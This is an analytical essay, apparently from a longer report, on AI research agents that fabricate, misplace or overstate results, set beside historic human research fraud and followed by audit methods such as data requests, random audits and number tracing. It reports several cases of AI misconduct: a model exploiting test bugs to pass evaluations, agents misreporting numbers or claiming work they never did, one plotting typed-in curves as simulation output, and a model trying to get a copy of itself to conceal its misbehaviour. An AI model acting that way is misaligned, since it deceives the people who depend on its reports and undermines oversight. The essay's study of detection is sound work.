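### A score that depends on how the evaluator counts cheating

In June 2026 the research organisation METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The tasks are mostly software problems, and a model can pass some of them by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

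METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some attempts, the model put code in an intermediate submission that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
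| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. The usual method gives a range of 5 to 40 hours, and leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. An evaluator who saw only whether each task passed would have arrived at the highest figure, with no reason to suspect it was inflated. METR could give the other two estimates because it had looked at how the model got its results.

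The evaluation is evidence that a capable model will sometimes satisfy the check without doing the task, even when the check is a program. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on approval, because the model didn't invent results in these examples and the evaluation wasn't designed to find out whether such training had caused the cheating. METR thinks that the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

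### Objections

**Evaluators can run tests.** If an evaluator can run a program or compare an answer with the source, a false claim of success gains little. This objection has good experimental support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues found much higher accuracy when the models had the whole story. But GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model can also exploit an executable test, so the test needs protection.

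Much of science has no equivalent of a software test. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) point out that a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas only new measurements can rule out a wrong explanation of an experiment. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded with defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for.

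The two results conflict less than they seem. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's range of plausible values ran from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The analyses differed mainly in that the second was less precise. Still, a reader who saw only one report would have come away with the answer its sponsor wanted. Neither agent fabricated anything, and rerunning the code would have confirmed both reports.

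**Developers can train models to be honest.** This has some support too. Anthropic compared ways of making models more truthful, testing them on models that generate statements they believe to be false. Training on general examples that discourage deception was among the most effective methods, as were prompts that encourage honesty. The idealised training formula also suggests that honesty training should help, because approval has less fabrication to amplify if a model rarely fabricates to begin with.

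Developers can also reward honest failures. If a well-documented negative result receives a reward of h instead of 0, the audit threshold becomes (1 − p)(1 − h)/(1 + c). With h = 0.8 and the earlier values, it falls from 0.35 to 0.07. But the evaluator must then value a disappointing report almost as much as a welcome one, which Mahoney's reviewers failed to do.

It is less clear whether honesty training survives later training on approval. METR raises the related concern that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The concern is reasonable, but so far the effect has not been measured.

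Much apparent fabrication may be plain error. Language models make false statements on many subjects, and there is good evidence that many of these need no motive to explain them. OpenAI found that its o3 model made more claims overall than the earlier o1, and so more accurate claims and more false ones. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* says that models rarely state an intention to lie before doing so, but that researchers more often catch them in self-serving falsehoods.

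Whether a model reports a false success deliberately or by accident matters for how much blame it deserves, if it can deserve any, but matters less for the effect of training. The report gets the same score either way, and so does any later copy of it. A false report of failure gets a low score, so such reports become rarer. Training on approval can therefore take a model that made errors in both directions and leave it making mostly errors that please the evaluator.

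Researchers could test whether approval training favours fabricated results by giving a model the same failed experiments before and after that training, and counting how many it reports as successes each time. Finding that a model's errors favour the expected result would not be enough to prove it, because a language model first learns to write likely text, and an expected result is often the most likely text.

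## What AI research agents have fabricated and who noticed

Stapel had no completed questionnaires to show, and Schön had deleted his raw files. A research agent normally leaves its code, logs and results in a folder, so anyone with access can compare what it reported with what it ran.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues made this comparison number by number. The papers they checked came from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues. For the benchmark, ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 problems, which were unpublished follow-ups to their own work in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each tried all 15, producing 135 papers.

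The annotators took 256 numbers from 18 of these papers and looked for the source of each one in the agent's files.

| What the annotators found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The right result supports the number | 158 |
| The number is in the files, but as something else | 47 |
| The number is not in the files | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

The sample included extra numbers that an automatic check had already matched to a source, so it makes the papers look better than they were. Corrected for this, the published figures imply that between a fifth and a third of the reported results lacked support. About four in five of the unsupported results were real values from the wrong place.

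One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the matching value in the files was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the baseline, the older method used for comparison. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57. The only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step took.

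These papers misreport real data. If the agents switched the numbers on purpose, this would be falsification, like Schön's reused curves and Hwang's relabelled photographs. But nobody has shown why the agents wrote what they did.

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so even these six are not proven fabrications.

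The annotators were members of the research team, and they sampled only numbers with a decimal point, a percentage sign or an exponent. They did not check whole numbers, such as how many times an agent claimed to have repeated an experiment. The finding that misplaced numbers outnumber missing ones therefore applies to reported measurements and provides little evidence about claims of work that never took place.

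### Work that the agents claimed but had not done

Lee and colleagues looked for such claims by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compare each paper with its code and logs and judge whether it met a list of integrity conditions, about 18 per paper. The agents had received the conditions in advance, but 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one.

Some papers had more than one fault. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work that it had not completed. Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers, which the agent had typed into the program, as calculated results.

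Some of these failures were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples from the judge's notes, such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. The test is also strict, because one fault fails the whole paper. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 conditions would pass only about 40% of the time.

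An agent's own checks can also mislead it about what it has done. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but copied the list of experiments from the first program. The check reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The team read the records of 64 attempts and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

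Earlier agents more clearly invented results. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. The agent often produced invented or unverified results after its code failed to run.

The 80% figure is imprecise because the team tested the experimental stage on only ten of the benchmark's 201 tasks. If eight of those ten went wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The figure also combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

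In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana.ai, running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy that recommendation programs use. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and several of its manuscripts contained made-up numbers. In one experiment meant to save energy, it reported better accuracy but used more computing power.

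*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares papers written by three programming agents. The researchers checked the papers by hand against the code and output, and counted a paper as mismatched if its results differed from the records or if it described components or settings that the code did not have. Kimi Code had by far the worst record, with mismatches in 77% of its papers and false references in 72%. It invented some results and reported baselines that it had never run.

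In the same study, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. It fabricated less as a result, but its papers also offered less evidence. An evaluator who rewards only ambitious claims would give it little credit for this.

### From a failed simulation to a finished figure

*PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, describes a clear case of fabrication. The agent had to carry out a density-matrix renormalization group (DMRG) calculation, which finds the lowest-energy state of a chain of interacting quantum particles.

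An exact description of such a chain quickly becomes too large to store. Forty particles with two possible states each have about a trillion joint states. DMRG keeps only the most important combinations. A warm-up stage builds the chain and gives a rough answer. The program then sweeps back and forth along the chain, improving the description at each position until the answer settles.

The agent wrote a program that appeared to contain all these parts, including the loops for the sweeps. But its sweep stage only repeated the warm-up, so the program never refined the rough answer. The scripts that drew the figures plotted exponential decay formulas, with constants the agent had typed in, instead of using the simulation.

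A reader who opened only the finished files would have found data in the required format and smooth, familiar curves. Many quantities in this area of physics fall off roughly exponentially, for example with distance along the chain, but a curve can have that shape and still be badly wrong. As a made-up example, suppose that a quantity falls with distance r as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the decay constant. If the true constant is 2 and the agent types in 5, the value at a distance of 20 is 0.018 instead of 0.000045, about 400 times too large. Both versions are straight lines on a logarithmic plot, so someone who checks only for exponential decay will accept either.

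In the real case, the data in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The testers could tell because they knew the correct values from the published work. Nobody has those values for a new research question, so a reader would have to open the plotting script to find the errors.

Schön likewise presented calculated curves as measurements. The agent's motive, if it had one, is unknown, but it did the same thing in several *PRBench* tasks: it wrote plausible code that failed or ran too slowly, then produced the required files from approximations, fixed values or fitted curves. Training on approval could reinforce this habit of fabricating only after a failure, but the test does not show that it did.

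### Whether newer models do better

*Into the Unknown* gives the best comparison between models because all nine agents worked on the same problems and had the same judge. The last column shows what share of the conditions about tracing numbers to the records each agent failed.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Number-tracing conditions failed |
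|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 5. The improvement is recent and uneven, since six of these nine models, all leading systems in 2026, did not pass on any paper.

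These figures do not show whether agents have improved since 2025. The 114 failures are 84% of the papers, close to the 80% that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these tasks were harder and one false detail was enough for a paper to fail.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so it might have been biased towards its own work. To check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Like GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, followed by Anthropic's and then the three open-weight models, so the ranking of the companies doesn't seem to come from the judge's bias. The pass rate does depend on the judge. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

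Opus 5.5 may also have improved less than it appears. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but an automatic check matched only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers to a suitably labelled result, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing conditions per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and the rest less accurately. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because their check also fails to match most sound numbers.

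### A plausible explanation that the data contradict

An agent can report its measurements correctly and still misstate what they mean. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish muons from electrons. He ran the test 20 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight times with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

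Eulig looked for runs in which the reported result held up but the agent defended it with physics its own data contradicted, or extended it to conditions the data did not support. He found this in four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs. He classified all the runs himself and set out to show that the problem exists, so these counts are not reliable estimates of how common it is.

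In three of the Claude cases, the agents made the same mistake. An electron produces a compact shower of particles, so it is natural to expect a sharp burst of light at the start. For each event, the agents calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of the time between the first and last photon. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons concentrate their light at the leading edge.

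But that early period gets longer if the last photon arrives late. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one stray photon arrives after 60. The first quarter of the event then lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains almost everything. Without the stray photon, it would last 2.5 nanoseconds and contain far less. Electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a late one.

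Eulig recalculated the early share for the same events with a fixed period of one nanosecond. The share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, the opposite of what the agents had concluded. A reviewer who recalculated the agents' own percentages would have found them accurate, and a reader who knew some physics might have expected the agents' explanation.

### Who noticed

Most of these discoveries came from people or programs, sometimes other agents, that had access to more than the paper itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. A main agent divided the work among subordinate agents, which invented or misrepresented a result five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the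 final draft.

The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers judged the agents' versions and rejected both. The rejections don't count as detecting fabrication. The agents had handled the programming well but made little scientific progress, and both of their papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Human experts also read some of the papers from *Into the Unknown*. The automated judge agreed with the experts on all 41 points they raised about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and on about 80% of the points about major weaknesses that the judge's conditions covered. But the experts assessed the papers, so their agreement doesn't confirm what the judge found in the logs.

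In MLR-Bench, an AI judge agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. That agreement doesn't show that they caught fabricated results, since two reviewers can agree because both missed the same one.

AI reviewers that see only the paper have a poor record. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system on Claude Sonnet 4 that improves on a published method and writes up the result. An AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, while papers from three earlier systems got between 2.75 and 3.30. The team still found important weaknesses when it read the papers itself and in reviews from a conference for AI-written papers. It lists fabricated descriptions among the problems that are hard to detect, and warns that systems could learn to raise their review scores without doing better research.

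Researchers have also tested AI reviewers with deliberately unsound papers. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity. A later audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores, and fabricated descriptions of figures they never received.

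Showing an AI reviewer the relevant records helps, but only partly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and candidate sources that their annotators had seen. It recognised nearly all the properly supported numbers, but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. In those cases the records contained a matching number, which the model mistook for the right one.

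### What AI reviewers prefer

AI reviewers already have some influence on what gets published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for one large AI conference as entirely AI-generated. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that an official trial at the previous year's conference gave some human reviewers AI feedback on their reviews, and 27% of them made changes.

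The evidence that AI reviewers favour prestige, as human reviewers do, is fairly consistent. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) lists several earlier studies. In one, identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution. Others found a preference for well-known authors, or for elite institutions and prominent male economists. In medicine, the effect of an author's institution was sometimes small but measurable.

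This would help a dishonest researcher with a famous name more than it would help an agent working under its own name. A well-known scientist who submitted an agent's fabricated results could benefit both from the reviewer's bias toward the name and from its failure to detect the fabrication.

AI reviewers also seem to prefer AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they scored these papers significantly higher than human papers on the same topic, while human reviewers showed no such preference. The AI reviewers favoured the style of AI-generated text and marked down critical statements, such as discussions of risk. Training an agent on these scores could therefore teach it to leave problems out of its papers.

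Weak papers may benefit most from LLM review. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers. Its ratings were close to those of human reviewers for the better papers but too high for the poorer ones.

It is much less clear whether AI reviewers prefer positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that they may judge failures badly because they have learned from a literature in which more than 85% of results are positive. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as an argument, not a finding. A direct test would repeat Leopold's experiment with AI reviewers, giving them two versions of a manuscript that differ only in the result. It is not clear that anyone has done this.

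### Whether the errors favour the expected result

These studies document invented results but do not show that agents tend to invent the results their evaluators expect. None reports how many errors favoured the agent's hypothesis and how many went against it. Those counts would help distinguish a bias towards expected results from random errors, which would sometimes make the agent's own method look worse.

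The examples from the judge's notes suggest that the agents' errors tended to make the work look more thorough, such as claiming 400 rounds of training instead of 320, or ten runs instead of nine. The agents may simply have described their plan instead of what happened. But these are a few selected examples, and errors that made the work look less thorough may have attracted less attention.

Selective reporting is better evidence that agents favour hoped-for results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Once the testers removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. The agents had produced the hoped-for result without inventing any numbers, much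 as some of Stapel's honest co-authors did when they reported only the experiments that worked.

Developers can build the same bias into a system. Jr. AI Scientist keeps changing its method until it beats the published one, for up to 50 rounds. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of beating the published method by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will do so is 92%. Miyai and colleagues say this process imitates how a student researcher works, and students may well work this way.

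Other evidence points the opposite way. Eulig gave five of his Claude agents, as background, the false claim that electrons should have the larger early share of photons. All five measured the share, found the opposite and said so. Both Gemini models also rejected the claim. Three other Claude agents had reached much the same false conclusion on their own. The five may have avoided the error because Eulig told them exactly which quantity to calculate, while the other three chose a misleading one themselves.

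This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether an agent gives in to an expectation, and the agents did well. But there were only seven runs, so even if all the agents were alike, the true rate of giving in could be as high as about one in three. The simulation also worked, so the agents had real data to report, whereas the fabrication in *PRBench* happened when the agent's program had failed.

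Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. Seven of the eleven people they asked had expected the agents to pick out favourable results or to keep trying analyses until one looked significant. The researchers had read the agents' code and their exchanges with the model rather than relying on the papers' own account.

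GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly on one problem in *Into the Unknown*, writing a paper that acknowledged that its method had missed an efficiency target and done worse than the baseline on three further materials. Lee and colleagues give this as an example of stopping too early, because the agent could have tried another method, but they say they don't object to the negative finding itself. A training score based on the scientist's targets would still have counted this honest report as a failure, because the paper didn't meet them.

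Researchers could begin to measure the tilt by checking whether each of the 47 misplaced numbers makes the paper's claim look better or worse than the correct number would. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur only about 4% of the time. Even that split would not prove a tilt, because when a method performs worse than its baseline, accidentally swapping the two numbers always makes the method look better. A stronger test would be to give two groups of agents the same data but opposite hypotheses and check whether their errors changed direction with the hypothesis.

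## Checks that do not depend on how plausible a result looks

An evaluator who can't tell from a report whether its result is invented can still open the data file, watch the measurement or audit randomly chosen reports. None of these checks depends on whether the result seems believable.

### Asking for the data behind a clinical trial

The best figures on what raw data reveal come from *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He looked for copied figures or rows, impossible values and wrong calculations. For 153 trials he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it.

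| What Carlisle had | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript and spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups were not comparable. Until spring 2019, Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only when a trial looked suspicious, as 16 of 314 did. The journal then began routinely requesting data from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and he got spreadsheets for 137 of the next 212 trials. More than 40% of those 137 contained false data, compared with half of the original 16, so his earlier suspicions explain little of the gap between the groups.

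The choice of countries may explain more, since he found far more zombies among trials from China and Egypt than from South Korea. But 29 of the later spreadsheets came from outside the seven countries. His breakdown by country shows false data in 12 of those 29, although only one was a zombie.

The gap probably exists mainly because spreadsheets contain much more to check. A typical manuscript gave ten averages and standard deviations for the patients at the start of the trial, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, re-sorted the rows and looked at the digits after the decimal point, much as Stapel's investigators did. The averages alone were a poor guide, because in 84% of the trials with false data, the treatment groups' starting averages were neither suspiciously different nor suspiciously similar.

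Carlisle counted data as false whether or not the authors knew, so "false" here does not mean fabricated. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after the authors corrected what the editors took to be honest mistakes. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) argues that checks on data can show that something is wrong with a paper, but only an investigation can find out why. Carlisle himself says that the zombie label was his opinion, and he judged some trials more harshly because of their authors' earlier submissions.

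Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later trials to see whether an editor could have recognised the 35 worst without the spreadsheets. The 35 were all single-centre trials and had slightly fewer authors than the rest, but nothing else reliably set them apart. They were no more likely than the others to report the outcome their authors expected.

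That finding counts somewhat against the idea that fabricators favour expected results, at least in this field. However, about two thirds of all the trials reported the expected outcome, which left little room for the worst trials to report it more often. The finding also suggests that an editor who asked for data only when a result was surprising, or only when it was convenient, would have been no better at catching the worst trials than one who chose at random.

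Checking a trial's spreadsheet can still miss fabricated data. Carlisle spent hours on one provisionally accepted trial but didn't notice until its fourth revision that sequences of numbers repeated in one group. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Carlisle also didn't see that three trials by the same team shared some patients, with altered ages, heights or weights, until he opened their files side by side.

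The check also takes time. Checking one spreadsheet with 536 rows and 91 columns took Carlisle more than 24 hours. He thinks most journals could manage this by automating part of the work and employing a part-time analyst.

Asking for the data takes much less work than analysing them, and has some effect even if nobody does the analysis. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, followed 68 trials whose authors received a routine request for data from *Anaesthesia* in 2023 and 2024. Authors sent the data for 59 trials. Six teams reported mistakes in their own manuscripts before anyone had pointed one out, and one team withdrew its paper without sending anything. Bramley did not check the numbers, so nobody can say whether the withdrawn paper was fraudulent or how many of the 59 files were sound.

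A single journal can do little to keep a bad trial out of print, because the authors can submit it elsewhere. By 2023, most of Carlisle's zombies had appeared in other journals, according to Medical Brief. Such trials can then influence treatment. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) describes a check of 374 trials that 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research had relied on. The checkers judged 95 of the trials too untrustworthy to include, and leaving them out changed 14 of the reviews.

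### Witnesses and records

Schön's results would have needed a different check, because he had left no raw files or witnesses. Beasley and colleagues had to decide what his co-authors should have done, and found that physicists had no agreed standard. They adopted a minimal set of working principles, under which everyone who signs a paper implicitly endorses it and bears some responsibility for its truth. Collaboration also requires trust, so no co-author has to answer for everything. How much each must answer for depends on their expertise, seniority and role in the work.

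By that standard, the committee thought that Schön's co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities. It left open the case of Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author who had presented the results at conferences. He replied that he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers. He later told Times Higher Education that his precautions had not been enough.

Brinkman, then president of the American Physical Society, urged physicists to consider how much responsibility co-authors have for the whole content of a paper. In November 2002 the society went further than the committee had, adopting guidelines that make some co-authors responsible for the entire paper, including those who vouch for the critical data, present the main findings at conferences or lead junior colleagues.

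These rules are clearer about whom to blame than about what to do. Batlogg could have taken full responsibility for the papers and still asked the same questions. Schön was good at answering questions, but producing a working device in front of a visitor would have been much harder for him. One trip to Konstanz for each major claim would have taken little time compared with the months that other laboratories lost.

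A witness needs some control over the sample as well as a view of the instrument. The laboratory that tested DNA for Hwang did its work correctly, but the two tubes it received held DNA from the same person. A witness there would have seen nothing wrong. To detect the fraud, the witness would have had to choose a dish of stem cells, take the sample and label it.

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees made more practical recommendations, which concern records more than witnesses:

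- Doctoral students in experimental psychology should normally collect, manage and analyse their own data.
- Supervisors should satisfy themselves that the data are genuine, and examiners should find out how the student obtained them. A journal's acceptance of a chapter is not enough.
- Researchers should archive completed questionnaires and recordings as well as the final data file, in a form that nobody can alter after the experiment.
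- Each paper should say where the raw data are, and journals should refuse papers that don't make them available.
- Psychologists should repeat experiments far more often, and at least some journals should publish the repetitions.

The committees also wanted each paper to state what every co-author is responsible for. If a paper doesn't, all its co-authors are responsible for everything in it, which is nearly the opposite of what Beasley's committee assumed.

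The rule about doctoral students would probably have prevented most of the fraud in the dissertations, because the Noort Committee found no fraud where students had kept control of all their data. The rule requires students to do the tedious work that Stapel had offered to do for them, and it doesn't protect against a student who fabricates data.

Unalterable storage can reveal only changes made after a file is saved. At Groningen, a copy of each file saved as soon as the assistant had typed in the data would have exposed every later change. It would not have exposed the fraud at Tilburg, because Stapel could have stored a file of data he had already invented.

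Tilburg also began requiring at least two supervisors for each doctoral student. That alone would have achieved little, since most of Stapel's students already had a second supervisor, who left the data to him. The university also appointed an independent confidential adviser, a retired professor of criminal law. This was a more useful change, because the previous adviser had been the rector.

### Scrutiny set by what is at stake

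The outside committee that reviewed *Science*'s handling of Hwang's papers found that the journal had followed its procedures, and recommended changing them. It proposed that editors assess the risk of each paper and look much harder at the few that would do the most damage if false. For those papers, authors would have to supply more of their primary data and say who had done which part of the work. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief, endorsed special scrutiny in a December 2006 editorial. By then the journal had also started screening the images in papers it was about to publish, a check that might have caught Hwang's duplicated photographs.

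A simple rule describes when such a check is worth making. If p is the probability that the result is fabricated, d the chance that the check exposes it, L the loss if nobody does, and C the cost of the check, then an editor should check when

p × d × L > C.

If 1% of papers are fabricated and a $2,000 check exposes 80% of them, the check is worthwhile when a false paper would cause more than $250,000 of damage. Hwang's second paper met that condition, since hospitals and governments were ready to spend far more than that on his method, and an outside test of a few cell lines would have been cheap.

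The rule protects against plausible fabrications only if the editor uses the same p for every paper. An editor who lowers p for a famous author or a convincing result will skip the papers that most need checking. The *Science* committee considered plausibility as well as stakes, singling out unexpected results along with those of great public interest.

Scrutinizing papers according to how much depends on them would also have missed Stapel's fraud, since the damage came from the number of papers, and no single paper about stereotypes was important enough to justify the expense of checking it.

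### Random audits

Random audits work well against someone who fabricates often. Suppose an institution audits 5% of all outputs, chosen by lot, and an audit exposes a fabrication 80% of the time. Each fabricated output then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of exposure, which is easy to ignore. Over 50 fabrications, the chance that at least one comes to light is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%.

The chance that an audit will have exposed at least one fabrication passes 50% at the seventeenth. Stapel had 55 fraudulent publications, and once an audit had exposed one, investigators would have had reason to examine the others.

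Suppose the institution instead spends the same effort on the 5% of outputs that look most surprising, and a careful fabricator's work falls into that group only once in 500. The chance of exposing any one fabrication drops to 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.16%, and the chance of exposing at least one of 50 is only about 8%. Dividing the effort equally between random audits and checks of surprising results is a reasonable compromise. A random audit of 2.5% of outputs still catches the fabricator 64% of the time, while the other half of the effort goes to surprising results, where most honest mistakes are.

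Carlisle's first policy, in effect an audit triggered by suspicion, covered 5% of the trials. He identified eight zombies in that period, some from the manuscript alone. Under the routine policy, 17% of submissions were zombies. If the same share of the earlier trials were zombies, there were about 52, and he missed roughly five out of six.

The 87% figure assumes that each audit has an independent 80% chance of success. Fabricators tend to repeat their methods, so a more realistic assumption may be that audits always expose four fabricators out of five and never expose the fifth, who simulates the data well. The chance of catching a fabricator after 50 fabrications is then 74%, and it can't rise above 80% however long the audits continue.

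Random audits also do little for the reader of any one paper. *Anaesthesia* received about 180 trials a year, so a 5% audit would cover nine spreadsheets. If a quarter of the trials were zombies, the audit would find about two and miss more than 40. When bad data are that common, checking every trial makes more sense.

A low audit rate deters a single fabrication only if the penalty is severe, for the same reasons that underlie the audit threshold for training. People usually face a severe penalty because one proven fraud can end a career, but for a model in training, the developer decides how severe the penalty is.

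However, auditors of AI systems have an advantage because copies of a model probably share the same tendencies. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reports in a month and fabricates results in 1% of them. A 5% audit would have a 98% chance of exposing at least one of the 100 fabrications, even if each user saw only a few reports and noticed nothing.

### Tracing an agent's numbers to its runs

An auditor checking a research agent's report can start by tracing each number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to do this. Finding a number somewhere in the agent's files doesn't show that it was the result of a run, because the files contain so many numbers that nearly any value turns up. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting.

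Their program therefore compares words as well as numbers. It collects the words around the number in the paper and the labels attached to each matching entry in the result files, and scores the overlap:

score = shared words / (√(all different words) × √(words in the paper's passage))

If the passage has six distinct words, the file entry has four, and three appear in both, there are seven distinct words in total. The score is then 3 / (√7 × √6) ≈ 0.46, above the program's minimum of 0.12.

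The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly wrong versions of the same number, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. If any decoy scores as high as the real number, the program does not certify the match, because it could be a coincidence.

The team compared three methods on 211 reported results that people had already traced by hand.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
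|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the best matches | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |
| Word overlap and decoys | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |

The program costs almost nothing to run and leaves 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers uncertified. But it also leaves half of the sound ones uncertified, so a person would have to check 126 numbers to find those 46. Treating every uncertified number as false would be unfair to the agent more often than not. Combining the program with Claude works better. On numbers that the team had not used to tune any of the methods, the program and Claude both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were properly supported.

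These proportions would differ in ordinary use because the sample favoured certified numbers. The program also ignores whole numbers, and it ran out of time on 15 of the benchmark's 135 papers because the result files were too large. Most importantly, a certified number can still come from a bad experiment.

An AI judge that reads the whole folder can look for more kinds of fault, including reported work that was never done. Its verdicts can be consistent without being correct. The benchmark's official judge graded each paper four times and gave the same answer every time on 90% of the conditions. But it agreed with a different model on only about 81% of the integrity conditions, so at least one of the two must often be wrong.

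### Rerunning the code and trying to break the claim

Rerunning an agent's code shows whether the program produces the reported results. This catches numbers that the agent typed straight into the paper, and if the auditor changes the random seed, it also catches results that depended on a lucky one. It would not have caught the *PRBench* agent, whose scripts would have drawn the same invented curves every time, so somebody has to read the code as well.

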